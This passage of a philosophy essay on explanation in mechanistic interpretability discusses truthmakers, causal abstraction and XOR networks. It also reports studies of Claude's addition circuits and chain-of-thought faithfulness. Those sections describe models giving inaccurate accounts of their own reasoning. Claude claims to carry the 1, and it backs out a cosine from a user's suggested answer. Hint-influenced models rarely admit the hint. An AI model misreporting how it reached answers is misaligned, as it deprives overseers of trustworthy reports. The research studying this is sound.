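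The arithmetic determines what the function returns. But a true statement about what a function returns is a necessary truth, and Asay and Baron point out that any object guarantees every necessary truth. Claude's weights guarantee that the function they define returns "Sacramento", and Suzy guarantees this too. Guaranteeing a truth is therefore not enough to be its truthmaker. Most truthmaker theorists also require that the truth hold in virtue of the truthmaker.

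The Dallas sentence is about a machine as well as a function. It implies that a particular chip would have returned "Sacramento" if somebody had overwritten the numbers in its memory. Suppose the chip had a fault that appeared only when somebody overwrote an activation. The weights and the original run would be the same, but the claim about the altered run might be false. The weights and the record of the run therefore don't guarantee that the claim is true, so they fail the same requirement that Suzy and wisdom failed.

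We can repair the answer by adding that the chip works correctly, meaning it would follow its instructions on whatever numbers it held, including numbers it will never hold. The easy answer then replaces a vast number of claims about Claude with one general claim about the chip. This helps researchers, because engineers test chips and anyone who uses a computer already relies on such a claim. But it doesn't satisfy a philosopher who wants a truthmaker for every claim about what would have happened. She can again propose laws of physics, powers of the silicon or other possible worlds as the truthmaker for the claim about the chip.

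Her proposals must all give the same results for the reruns. A theory of laws that implied "Boise" where Claude returned "Sacramento" would be wrong. Someone who asked why Claude said "Austin" would therefore learn nothing more about its answers by finding out which proposal was correct.

The truth of a sentence may require more to exist than a person claims by using it. "There is water in the glass" cannot be true unless there is hydrogen in the glass, but people who knew nothing of hydrogen have said it truthfully for thousands of years. Similarly, if truthmaker theorists are right, the Dallas sentence cannot be true without a truthmaker, but a researcher can assert it without claiming that there is one.

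A theory about whether laws or powers lie behind the chip's behaviour predicts no new behaviour of Claude's, so it would not correct or extend the explanation of "Austin". A truthmaker theorist might reply that finding the truthmaker would improve the explanation in the same way that chemistry improved people's understanding of water. But people also learned from chemistry what they could do with water, such as split it into two gases. The theory could still answer a philosophical question that interests people, and Woodward's interventionism does not rule out pursuing it.

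### Explanatory realism

Some philosophers would reject this separation of the explanation from what underlies it. According to explanatory realism, information explains a fact only if it is about things that stand in a relation of productive determination to something the fact is about, meaning that they bring it about or make it the case. The usual examples of such relations are causation and grounding. In grounding, a more basic fact makes a less basic one hold. The Texas group in Claude's graph might be an example of grounding, because the group is active in virtue of its member features being active, but they do not cause its activity as a separate event.

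Realists offer this as a necessary condition for explaining, but usually not as a sufficient one. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window and a raindrop slightly alters the rock's path, but the rock would have broken the window anyway. On many theories, the raindrop is among the causes of the breaking. But it explains only why the window broke at that exact spot, not why it broke at all.

The philosopher Elanor Taylor argued in 2018 that some explanations do not meet the realists' condition. She gives four kinds: explanations by analogy, explanations by rules, explanations that reduce an alternative to absurdity, and some statistical explanations. In her example of an analogy, a furnace keeps its temperature at 68 degrees Fahrenheit because it is like a person who wants that temperature. People act to get what they want, so we can expect the furnace to keep to its setting. Taylor thinks this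 explains the steady temperature without describing its causes, since the mechanism in a furnace is nothing like a person's desires.

Realists can reply that the analogy describes the causes, though vaguely. According to the analogy, the furnace adjusts its heat to the conditions around it, as someone with a fixed aim adjusts her actions. Vague information about causes is often enough. If an insurance agent wants to know whether an earthquake or a person broke a window, "someone threw a rock" is a good explanation. Comparing the furnace to a random process would explain nothing, because that analogy would be false.

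This reply is convincing for the furnace. We could similarly say that Claude answered like a pupil who works out which state Dallas is in and then recalls its capital. We would then expect an intermediate step, and a different answer if somebody changed that step. If Claude had recalled a memorised sentence, the comparison would be misleading. But the reply works equally well for an interventionist, who can say that the analogy explains because we can use it to predict what would happen if somebody swapped the intermediate step. The reply also has a weakness as a general defence of realism. Realists respond to each counterexample by finding hidden information about determination or by denying that the example is a real explanation, so they need a way to recognise explanations that does not already assume their theory.

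The word "productive" is hard to apply in another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. When a prompt mentions a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress them, and Claude answers partly because they are inactive. Like the gardener's failure to water the plant, their inactivity may make a difference to what happens but does not seem to produce it. A realist can say that the known-name features produce the answer, but they do so partly by preventing other features from being active. She must then count prevention as production, which brings her closer to the view that causes are difference-makers. Attribution graphs have a similar difficulty, since by default they show only active features.

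Taylor has also defended the idea that relations can back explanations even if explanatory realism is false. This allows a position between the truthmaker and connective readings. Someone could hold that something must back a good explanation of "Austin", such as a pattern of dependence that the swaps reveal, without inferring that the pattern is part of the world's basic structure. The hand-made groups in an attribution graph make this position attractive. Researchers put a feature for Texas law in the "Texas" group because that suited the prompt, but they could have grouped it differently. Their choice affects which groups appear in the explanation, but not the results of suppressing a given group.

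### Could an experiment decide between the readings?

An experiment could easily have shown that the Dallas sentence was false. If Claude had kept answering "Austin" no matter how the researchers changed the Texas features, and nothing had compensated for the change, supporters of all three readings would have rejected the sentence. If later work showed that most of the answer came through a shortcut, they could all accept the same correction.

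To separate the readings, researchers would need a case where the two give different results. Such a case might involve two copies of Claude with the same activations and answers, whose answers would also change in the same way under every possible intervention. On the interventional reading, the Dallas sentence is true of both copies or of neither. Someone who believes in a further relation of production might think it is present in one copy and missing from the other. But no experiment could show which copy had it, because experimenters can only observe runs and intervene in them, and by assumption the copies don't differ under either.

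A truthmaker theorist can deny that there could be two such copies, on the grounds that if they are alike in all these ways, whatever makes the sentence true of one is also present in the other. The readings would then agree about every case, and she would have to defend hers on general grounds, for example that it treats "Claude would have said Sacramento" the same way as "Suzy is wise". Asay and Baron's argument is of this kind, and no result about Claude would count for or against it.

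The connective reading is partly a claim about English, so evidence about speakers could bear on it. Linguists could study whether people use "because" as if it named a relation, for example whether they count instances of that relation or ask where it is. Such evidence still wouldn't settle whether the relation exists. Few philosophers have concluded that sakes exist, even though people speak of doing things for one another's sakes and of doing two things for the same sake.

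## 36 + 59: the model's own account of its answer

The Anthropic researchers who studied the Dallas prompt also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Schools teach addition this way, and every step is correct. But the researchers traced the computation that had produced "95" and found a different method.

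### Two paths to 95

In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, Claude works out roughly how large the sum is and, separately, what its last digit is.

On the rough path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such a pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Suppose the rough path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97. Only one of them, 95, ends in 5. (The full graph also has a path of medium precision.)

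The feature for 6 + 9 works like a memorised entry in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and stays inactive unless the total is high enough, say above zero. If it reads two numbers a and b separately, its total has the form

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,

so f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one total on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore can't detect a sum of 5, but it can easily detect one pair. Let u(6) = 1, v(9) = 1, all other values of u and v be 0, and c = −1.5. The total is 0.5 for 6 + 9 and at most −0.5 for every other pair. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then collect the signals from 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on.

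To test the graph on Claude itself, the researchers set one group of features at a time to the negative of its usual value.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| Numbers ending in 6 | Last-digit path suppressed, rough path mostly intact; Claude answers 98 |
| Numbers ending in 9 | Last-digit path suppressed, rough path mostly intact; Claude answers 91 |
| Approximate sizes of the two numbers | Rough path suppressed, last-digit path intact |
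| The pair 6 + 9 | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sums ending in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because by the same logic suppressing the 9 should have given 92.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, Claude used it to predict the year of publication, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998, as they expected.

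### Could Claude have carried the 1 after all?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes an explanation that returns the same outputs as the model from a faithful one, whose steps match the model's steps. Carrying gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, so it matches Claude's outputs whenever Claude adds correctly, and only evidence about Claude's steps can count against it as an explanation.

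If Claude had carried, some activation would have recorded that 6 and 9 make more than ten, and erasing it should have changed the answer from 95 to 85. The size of the sum would also have depended on the last digits, because the tens column includes the carried 1. But when the researchers suppressed the last digits, the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact, which is the best evidence against carrying. The answer 98 is much weaker evidence, since someone who carried would also get 98 from 39 + 59.

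The graph leaves part of the computation unexplained, and that part could include a carrying step. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network that handled carries in five-digit addition but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through several columns. But even if Claude also has a carrying step, its account leaves out two paths that changed the answer when the researchers altered them.

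To check whether Claude adds differently in a conversation than when it completes a bare sum, the researchers traced the "95" in the conversation and found the same features. They think the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody had described in words. In a summary of the research, Anthropic points out that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either.

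### How often models mention what changed their answers

Claude explained its sum only after giving the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, so it might be a better guide to how the model reached it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers usually test such reasoning by looking for inconsistencies in a model's behaviour, because its internal processes are hard to read.

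The Anthropic researchers did examine the model's internal computation in a few cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, by 5. The user said they had worked it out and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph shows that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning led to the new one. On a similar problem that used the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute, it got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

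Larger studies add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the earlier work. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that biasing a prompt towards a certain answer, for example by attributing that answer to an expert, changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that learned to exploit hints through further training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

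Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 four-option multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, chosen at random. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave a different answer without it and switched to the hinted one. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

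Young's second method searched the reasoning for keywords and sent cases without a match to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint cited | Switches | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
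| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The keyword search accepted any statement that the professor believes something, whereas Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model could mention the professor's opinion, write that it will work out the problem independently, and then choose the professor's answer. It would then have mentioned the hint that changed its answer without giving that hint as a reason.

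DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its 2025 rate of 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. These rates therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so neither is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a few switches may have had causes other than the hint. If a model changed its answer at random, it would pick the hinted option about a third of the time. Running each question several times without a hint would show how often answers change at random. The tests also detect only one kind of false account, since a model may mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else.

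On average, Young found keywords about the hint in the models' reasoning 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The figures don't establish this, because a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint.

### What a model can put into words

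Research that Anthropic published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, may help explain why a model's reports and computations can differ. The researchers looked for activations that a model is ready to express in words. For each layer l, they computed

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h_l,

where h_l is the list of activations in that layer and h_final is the list in the last layer, at the same or a later position in the text. The derivative measures how a small change in the first list would affect the second, and the average is over a thousand prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce sooner or later. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. It also gives a direction for each word, so they can swap one word for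 another inside the model.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer, but after the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then split a fuller representation of each concept into the part the lens picks up and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

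Models can report what is in this small part, and they sometimes also use it to reason. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal as a spider, and replacing "spider" with "ant" in this part changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated step of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

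In other tasks, the swaps changed what the model reported but not what it did. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were about the same length. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line, but when asked how long the lines were, it answered 65 instead of 46. These tests used only eight and eleven passages, but the results were nearly the same on all of them. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

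Models may add small numbers the way they break lines, using processing they can't report. Swaps of number words often failed, which the researchers say could mean either this or that the lens misses how models represent small numbers. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. A model might therefore be able to report that it reached 21 on the way without being able to report how it added 4 and 17.

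### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers faced a similar problem about people long before language models. In the early 1960s, many of them thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. On that view, this explains his kneeling without citing the decision as a cause, perhaps by showing that kneeling made sense given what he wanted.

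Donald Davidson objected in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman visits her rich aunt in hospital. She is fond of her aunt and hopes to inherit her money. Either reason would make the visit sensible, but she may have gone only out of fondness. If explaining an action meant only showing that it was reasonable, the inheritance would explain the visit just as well. "Because" must therefore add something, and Davidson thought it adds causation. According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, the main argument for this is that there is no real alternative. The dominant view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such explanations are somehow causal.

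The school method relates to Claude's answer roughly as the inheritance relates to the visit. The method makes 95 the right answer, Claude can evidently recite it, and Claude's answer agrees with it. None of this shows that Claude answered 95 because of the method.

Davidson also believed that causes and effects always fall under strict laws, though not laws about reasons, but his argument doesn't depend on this. It requires a difference between a reason that moved someone and one that didn't, which an interventional claim can supply. If the aunt had left her money to a museum, her niece would still have come, but if the niece had stopped caring about her aunt, she would have stayed at home. (If the money would have been enough to bring her once the fondness was gone, it was a backup, like the spare heads in GPT-2, and we would also have to say which motive actually moved her.) Some philosophers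 of action look for something less demanding than Davidson's causes. *Reasons for Action* (2011) offers an account that it describes as "minimal and formal" but that still gives the agent's own reasons a role.

### An answer to which question?

Someone might defend Claude by saying it answered a different question. When a teacher asks a pupil how she got 95, a good answer is a series of steps that proves the sum is right, even if she remembered the answer from the day before.

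Bas van Fraassen's 1980 theory of explanation allows for this. In it, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which has three parts: a topic P, a set X of alternatives that includes P, and a relevance relation R. "Because A" answers the question if P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A stands in the relation R to P and X. The context of the question determines X and R. Here, P is that Claude answered 95, and the alternative is that it answered 85. For the teacher, A is relevant if it is a step in showing that 95 is correct, so the fact that 6 + 9 makes 15 is a good answer. For the researcher, A is relevant if it affected what Claude returned. Claude's reply described, in the past tense, steps it had supposedly taken, so it answered the researcher's question, and the answer was probably false.

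Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation R. Shaheen (2017), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*, calls it a common allegation that "anything goes" on this theory. Any true statement could be made relevant to the question about Claude's sum. For example, we could define R as the relation that holds only between that question and the statement that Austin is the capital of Texas. The statement would then be relevant by definition, and the theory would imply that Claude answered 95 because Austin is the capital of Texas. Nobody would use such a relation, but astrologers sincerely use one between planets and human lives, and the theory seems to let them explain events with it.

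One way to limit R would be to look at what "because" means. Shaheen discusses an argument by Díez and colleagues that there are no "substantive and context-invariant constraints" on explanatory information, and that "because" doesn't require explanations to run in only one direction. Shaheen thinks the linguistic evidence doesn't support their argument. But even if "because" does require a single direction, that wouldn't rule out Claude's story about carrying the 1, because the carry would have come before the answer.

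A deflationist who thinks an explanation is whatever satisfies the person asking can't reject the story either, since most people would find it satisfying. But deflationists can describe the use of "because" more fully than that. Someone who accepts that Claude got 95 by carrying will expect the tens digit to depend on the sum of the last digits, and will expect 85 if the carried 1 is removed. We can turn these expectations into a relevance relation on which A is relevant if changing what A describes, while holding other specified parts of the computation fixed, would change Claude's answer from 95 to one of the alternatives. The capital of Texas fails this test because changing it would not change the sum. The features for 6 + 9 pass. We know of no activation for the carried 1 that could pass, and the part of the computation that determines the sum's size did not respond to the last digits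 in the way carrying requires.

Kitcher and Salmon could reply that this brings back the objective relevance they accused van Fraassen of leaving out. It does, but only by adding claims about interventions. Rejecting Claude's account this way requires no view about whether causes produce their effects or about what makes claims about interventions true. It also doesn't require the same relevance relation for every question. If a pupil asks why 36 + 59 is 95 and not 85, the answer should mention the carried 1, and experiments on Claude are irrelevant.

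## Exclusive-or: several explanations that fit one network

Carrying the 1 was a plausible explanation of how Claude computed the sum, but experiments on the model counted against it. Experiments do not always narrow the explanations to one. Even a tiny network that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, has more than one explanation that passes the usual tests.

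Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and each of these is either on (1) or off (0):

- h₁ is on if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, so it is on when at least one input is on.
- h₂ is on if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, so it is on when both inputs are on.
- The output is on if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5, so it is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
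|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Three candidates

Here are three explanations of how the network gets its answers:

- **OR and not AND.** It works out whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and returns 1 if at least one is on but not both.
- **Counting.** It counts the inputs that are on and returns 1 if the count is 1.
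- **One without the other.** It checks for x₁ without x₂ and for x₂ without x₁, and returns 1 if it finds either.

All three algorithms give the right output for every input, so they differ only in their intermediate steps. Researchers use causal abstraction to compare these steps with the network's. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

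The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher replaces some of the network's activations with their values on another input, makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm, and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the outputs agree.

For "OR and not AND", the variable "at least one" corresponds to h₁ and "both" corresponds to h₂. Suppose the researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces h₂ with its value on (1, 1). Both hidden units are now on, so the output is 0. The same change in the algorithm leaves "at least one" true and makes "both" true, so its output is also 0. The outputs agree in every other interchange because the units and the variables always have the same values and combine in the same way.

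Under the counting explanation, the two units together represent 0 if both are off, 1 if only h₁ is on, and 2 if both are on. As long as the researcher replaces both h₁ and h₂ with their values from the same input, the network's output always matches what counting predicts. But if she runs the network on (0, 0) and takes only h₂ from (1, 1), then h₁ is off and h₂ is on, which does not correspond to any count. The network returns 0, as "OR and not AND" predicts. A defender of counting could decide that this state means 0 or 2, and either would give the right output, but the counting explanation gives no reason to choose one over the other.

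The explanation "one without the other" requires a variable that is on for (1, 0) and off for (0, 1). The hidden units have the same values for both inputs, so nothing computed from them can be that variable. The researcher can therefore rule out this explanation before intervening on anything.

Replacing the whole hidden layer with its values from another input is a weak test, because the network then always gives that input's output. An even simpler explanation also passes, which is that the hidden layer already contains the answer and the output unit copies it. The map would assign yes to "h₁ on, h₂ off" and no to everything else. This explanation is true of the network, but it leaves out how the hidden layer arrived at the answer.

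### Counting the explanations of trained networks

The network above is hand-designed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many explanations fit networks that learn exclusive-or from examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

In one search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer for every input. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, a rule such as AND or OR. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

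One unit can be read as different logic gates because its activation is a number, and we have to choose which values count as true. Suppose a unit returns x₁ + x₂, which is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we count values above 0.5 as true, and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. A reading is acceptable only if the later units also have readings that agree with it.

The other search started from the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of units that could correspond to their intermediate steps. They kept only mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy and found 159 in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

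Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks of different sizes, each trained to compute one logic gate. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

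The explanations probably conflict less than these counts suggest. A circuit is counted twice if it works both with and without an idle connection. If one layer computes AND and the next passes the result on, an algorithm's AND step can correspond to a unit in either layer, and the two mappings hardly conflict. Running a circuit by itself also shows only what it could do, not what it contributes within the whole network. GPT-2's backup heads can supply a name when the name mover heads are missing, but it would be wrong to explain an ordinary run by the backup heads alone.

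The two algorithms that passed every interchange test are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or different locations. By this definition, "OR and not AND" and counting are incompatible, even though h₁ + h₂ equals the count for every input and each algorithm can be translated into the other. Some of the conflicts in the trained networks may be this mild. Still, the tests did not single out one explanation, which is the paper's main claim.

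Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They grant that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

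### When the map does the work

In larger networks, a variable rarely corresponds to a few particular units. Researchers therefore use a function φ, called an alignment map, to transform a layer's activations h into a new list φ(h). They replace some entries of that list with entries computed from another input, then transform the result back with φ⁻¹. The alignment map is usually linear, such as a rotation of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

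Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test is nearly empty. If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few further assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences.
- In every layer, different inputs have different activations.
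- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, φ can work like a lookup table. Because every input has its own activations, φ can map them to the values the algorithm would have computed for that input. After an interchange, φ⁻¹ can map the resulting values to activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

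The hand-made network breaks the assumption about different activations because its hidden units have the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is why "one without the other" failed. But training rarely produces exactly equal activations. If h₁ were 1 for (1, 0) and 1.01 for (0, 1), a lookup table could use the difference to tell the inputs apart, and "one without the other" could then pass the test.

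There would still be a good reason to reject it. If a researcher rounded off the hundredth, the network would give the same answers, even though nothing in its hidden layer could then correspond to "x₁ without x₂". It would be odd if the network relied on a step that can be removed without changing its answers. The interchange test would not detect this, because it only swaps in values that the network produces on other inputs.

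Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. In one task, a network received four items and had to decide whether

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄),

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. This is the opposite of exclusive-or, applied to two comparisons. The algorithm they tested makes the two comparisons first and then compares the results. With linear maps, accuracy was much lower in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons take place early. With a more powerful non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights, which had not learned anything.

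An algorithm that copies the first item and works out the rest in one step did much worse, scoring around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was not powerful enough for this algorithm. So a map can exist in theory without being easy to find.

They then tested Pythia language models on choosing an indirect object, as GPT-2 does with "Mary". The algorithm looks at the third name in the sentence, which repeats one of the first two, and picks the other. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. An untrained model cannot choose the right name, so the map must have learned to do so. Probes have the same weakness, because a powerful probe can memorise labels that have nothing to do with grammar.

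One remedy is to require that a map work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with some names and tested them on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. But the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so this requirement helps only if researchers choose the new cases carefully.

Another remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, whereas accuracy with the most complex map was almost perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear map better reflects what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. There is also evidence that networks store some information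 non-linearly.

Researchers could also report how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang compared real labels with random ones. This would show how much of the fit comes from the map, though not which explanation is right. For the hand-made network, the map for "OR and not AND" only names the two units, so it adds nothing to the fit. The theorem therefore doesn't make that explanation empty, only the claim that an algorithm fits under some map or other.

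### One true explanation

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think there is a single explanation for researchers to find. They require an explanation in this field to be about the network rather than the software around it, refutable, ontic and causal-mechanistic. An ontic explanation mentions only real things. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" is not ontic, because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions real atoms but is not causal-mechanistic, because it leaves out the steps.

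"OR and not AND" meets these requirements. The two units exist, they respond to the inputs, and the output responds to them. "One without the other" fails because nothing in the hidden layer corresponds to its intermediate steps, so the requirements exclude an explanation that comparing outputs could not. But counting seems to meet them too. The pair of units holds the count, though neither unit does alone, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not expect the variables of a computation to be single units. A more substantive theory of causation would not decide between the two remaining explanations. If some power or law connects the states of the chip, it does so whether we describe those states as a count or as two gates.

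Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a single explanation by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They first argue that a network that predicts new cases extremely well would be a miracle if its internal structure did not correspond to structure in the world. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure its "ur-explanation". They also argue that it would be a miracle if a researcher's explanation correctly predicted the activations in each layer and held up under interventions without roughly matching the ur-explanation. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

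Even if the argument works, it supports only the claim that successful explanations are roughly true, not that there is only one. "OR and not AND" and counting both predict the hidden units perfectly, and this is no miracle, because h₁ + h₂ is the count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that these are one explanation in two notations. That is plausible here, but then "unique" means "unique apart from translation", and they need a rule for which translations are allowed. If any translation were allowed, nearly every algorithm would count as a version of the same explanation, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

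They could also reply that exclusive-or is a poor test because it has only four inputs, which leaves hardly any new cases to predict. Networks that succeed at many things may have fewer explanations. In small networks, the number of explanations fell as the networks learned more gates but rose steeply with network size. Language models are both larger and more versatile, so these results don't show whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

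Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have, what they want to do with it and how much precision they need. Even a unique ur-explanation could therefore have many good descriptions, and someone choosing between "OR and not AND" and counting would still need other grounds for the choice.

### Claiming only what the explanations share

Joshi and colleagues take a more modest view, which they trace to structuralism in the philosophy of science. Structuralists hold that scientific knowledge is about relations that stay the same under different descriptions, not about what things are in themselves. For example, a point has different numbers in Cartesian and polar coordinates, but its location is the same. Joshi and colleagues group all the explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish, and claim only what they all have in common.

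Which explanations should be grouped together depends on which tests researchers can run. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so telling them apart takes a magnet. A researcher who can change h₁ and h₂ only as a pair is in a similar position. She can't distinguish "OR and not AND" from counting, or either of them from the explanation that the hidden layer already contains the answer. But all three imply that the output depends on the hidden layer and that it makes no difference which of the two inputs was on, so she can claim both of these things. If she can also change h₂ by itself, she can add that turning it on has no effect while h₁ is off.

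This view works well for the example, and it does not require deciding whether "OR" is the correct name for something in the network. It also explains why the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require finding only a group of related variables, whereas knowledge editing requires finding individual ones. Similarly, someone who only wants to switch the output on can treat h₁ and h₂ as a pair, but someone repairing h₂ needs to know what it does by itself.

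A researcher who has the program can intervene however she likes, and in the small network she can try all four combinations of h₁ and h₂. After that, "OR and not AND" and counting differ mostly in vocabulary. In a language model, nobody can try every combination, and explanations that fit all the tests so far may predict different results on the next one, so claims should be limited to the available interventions.

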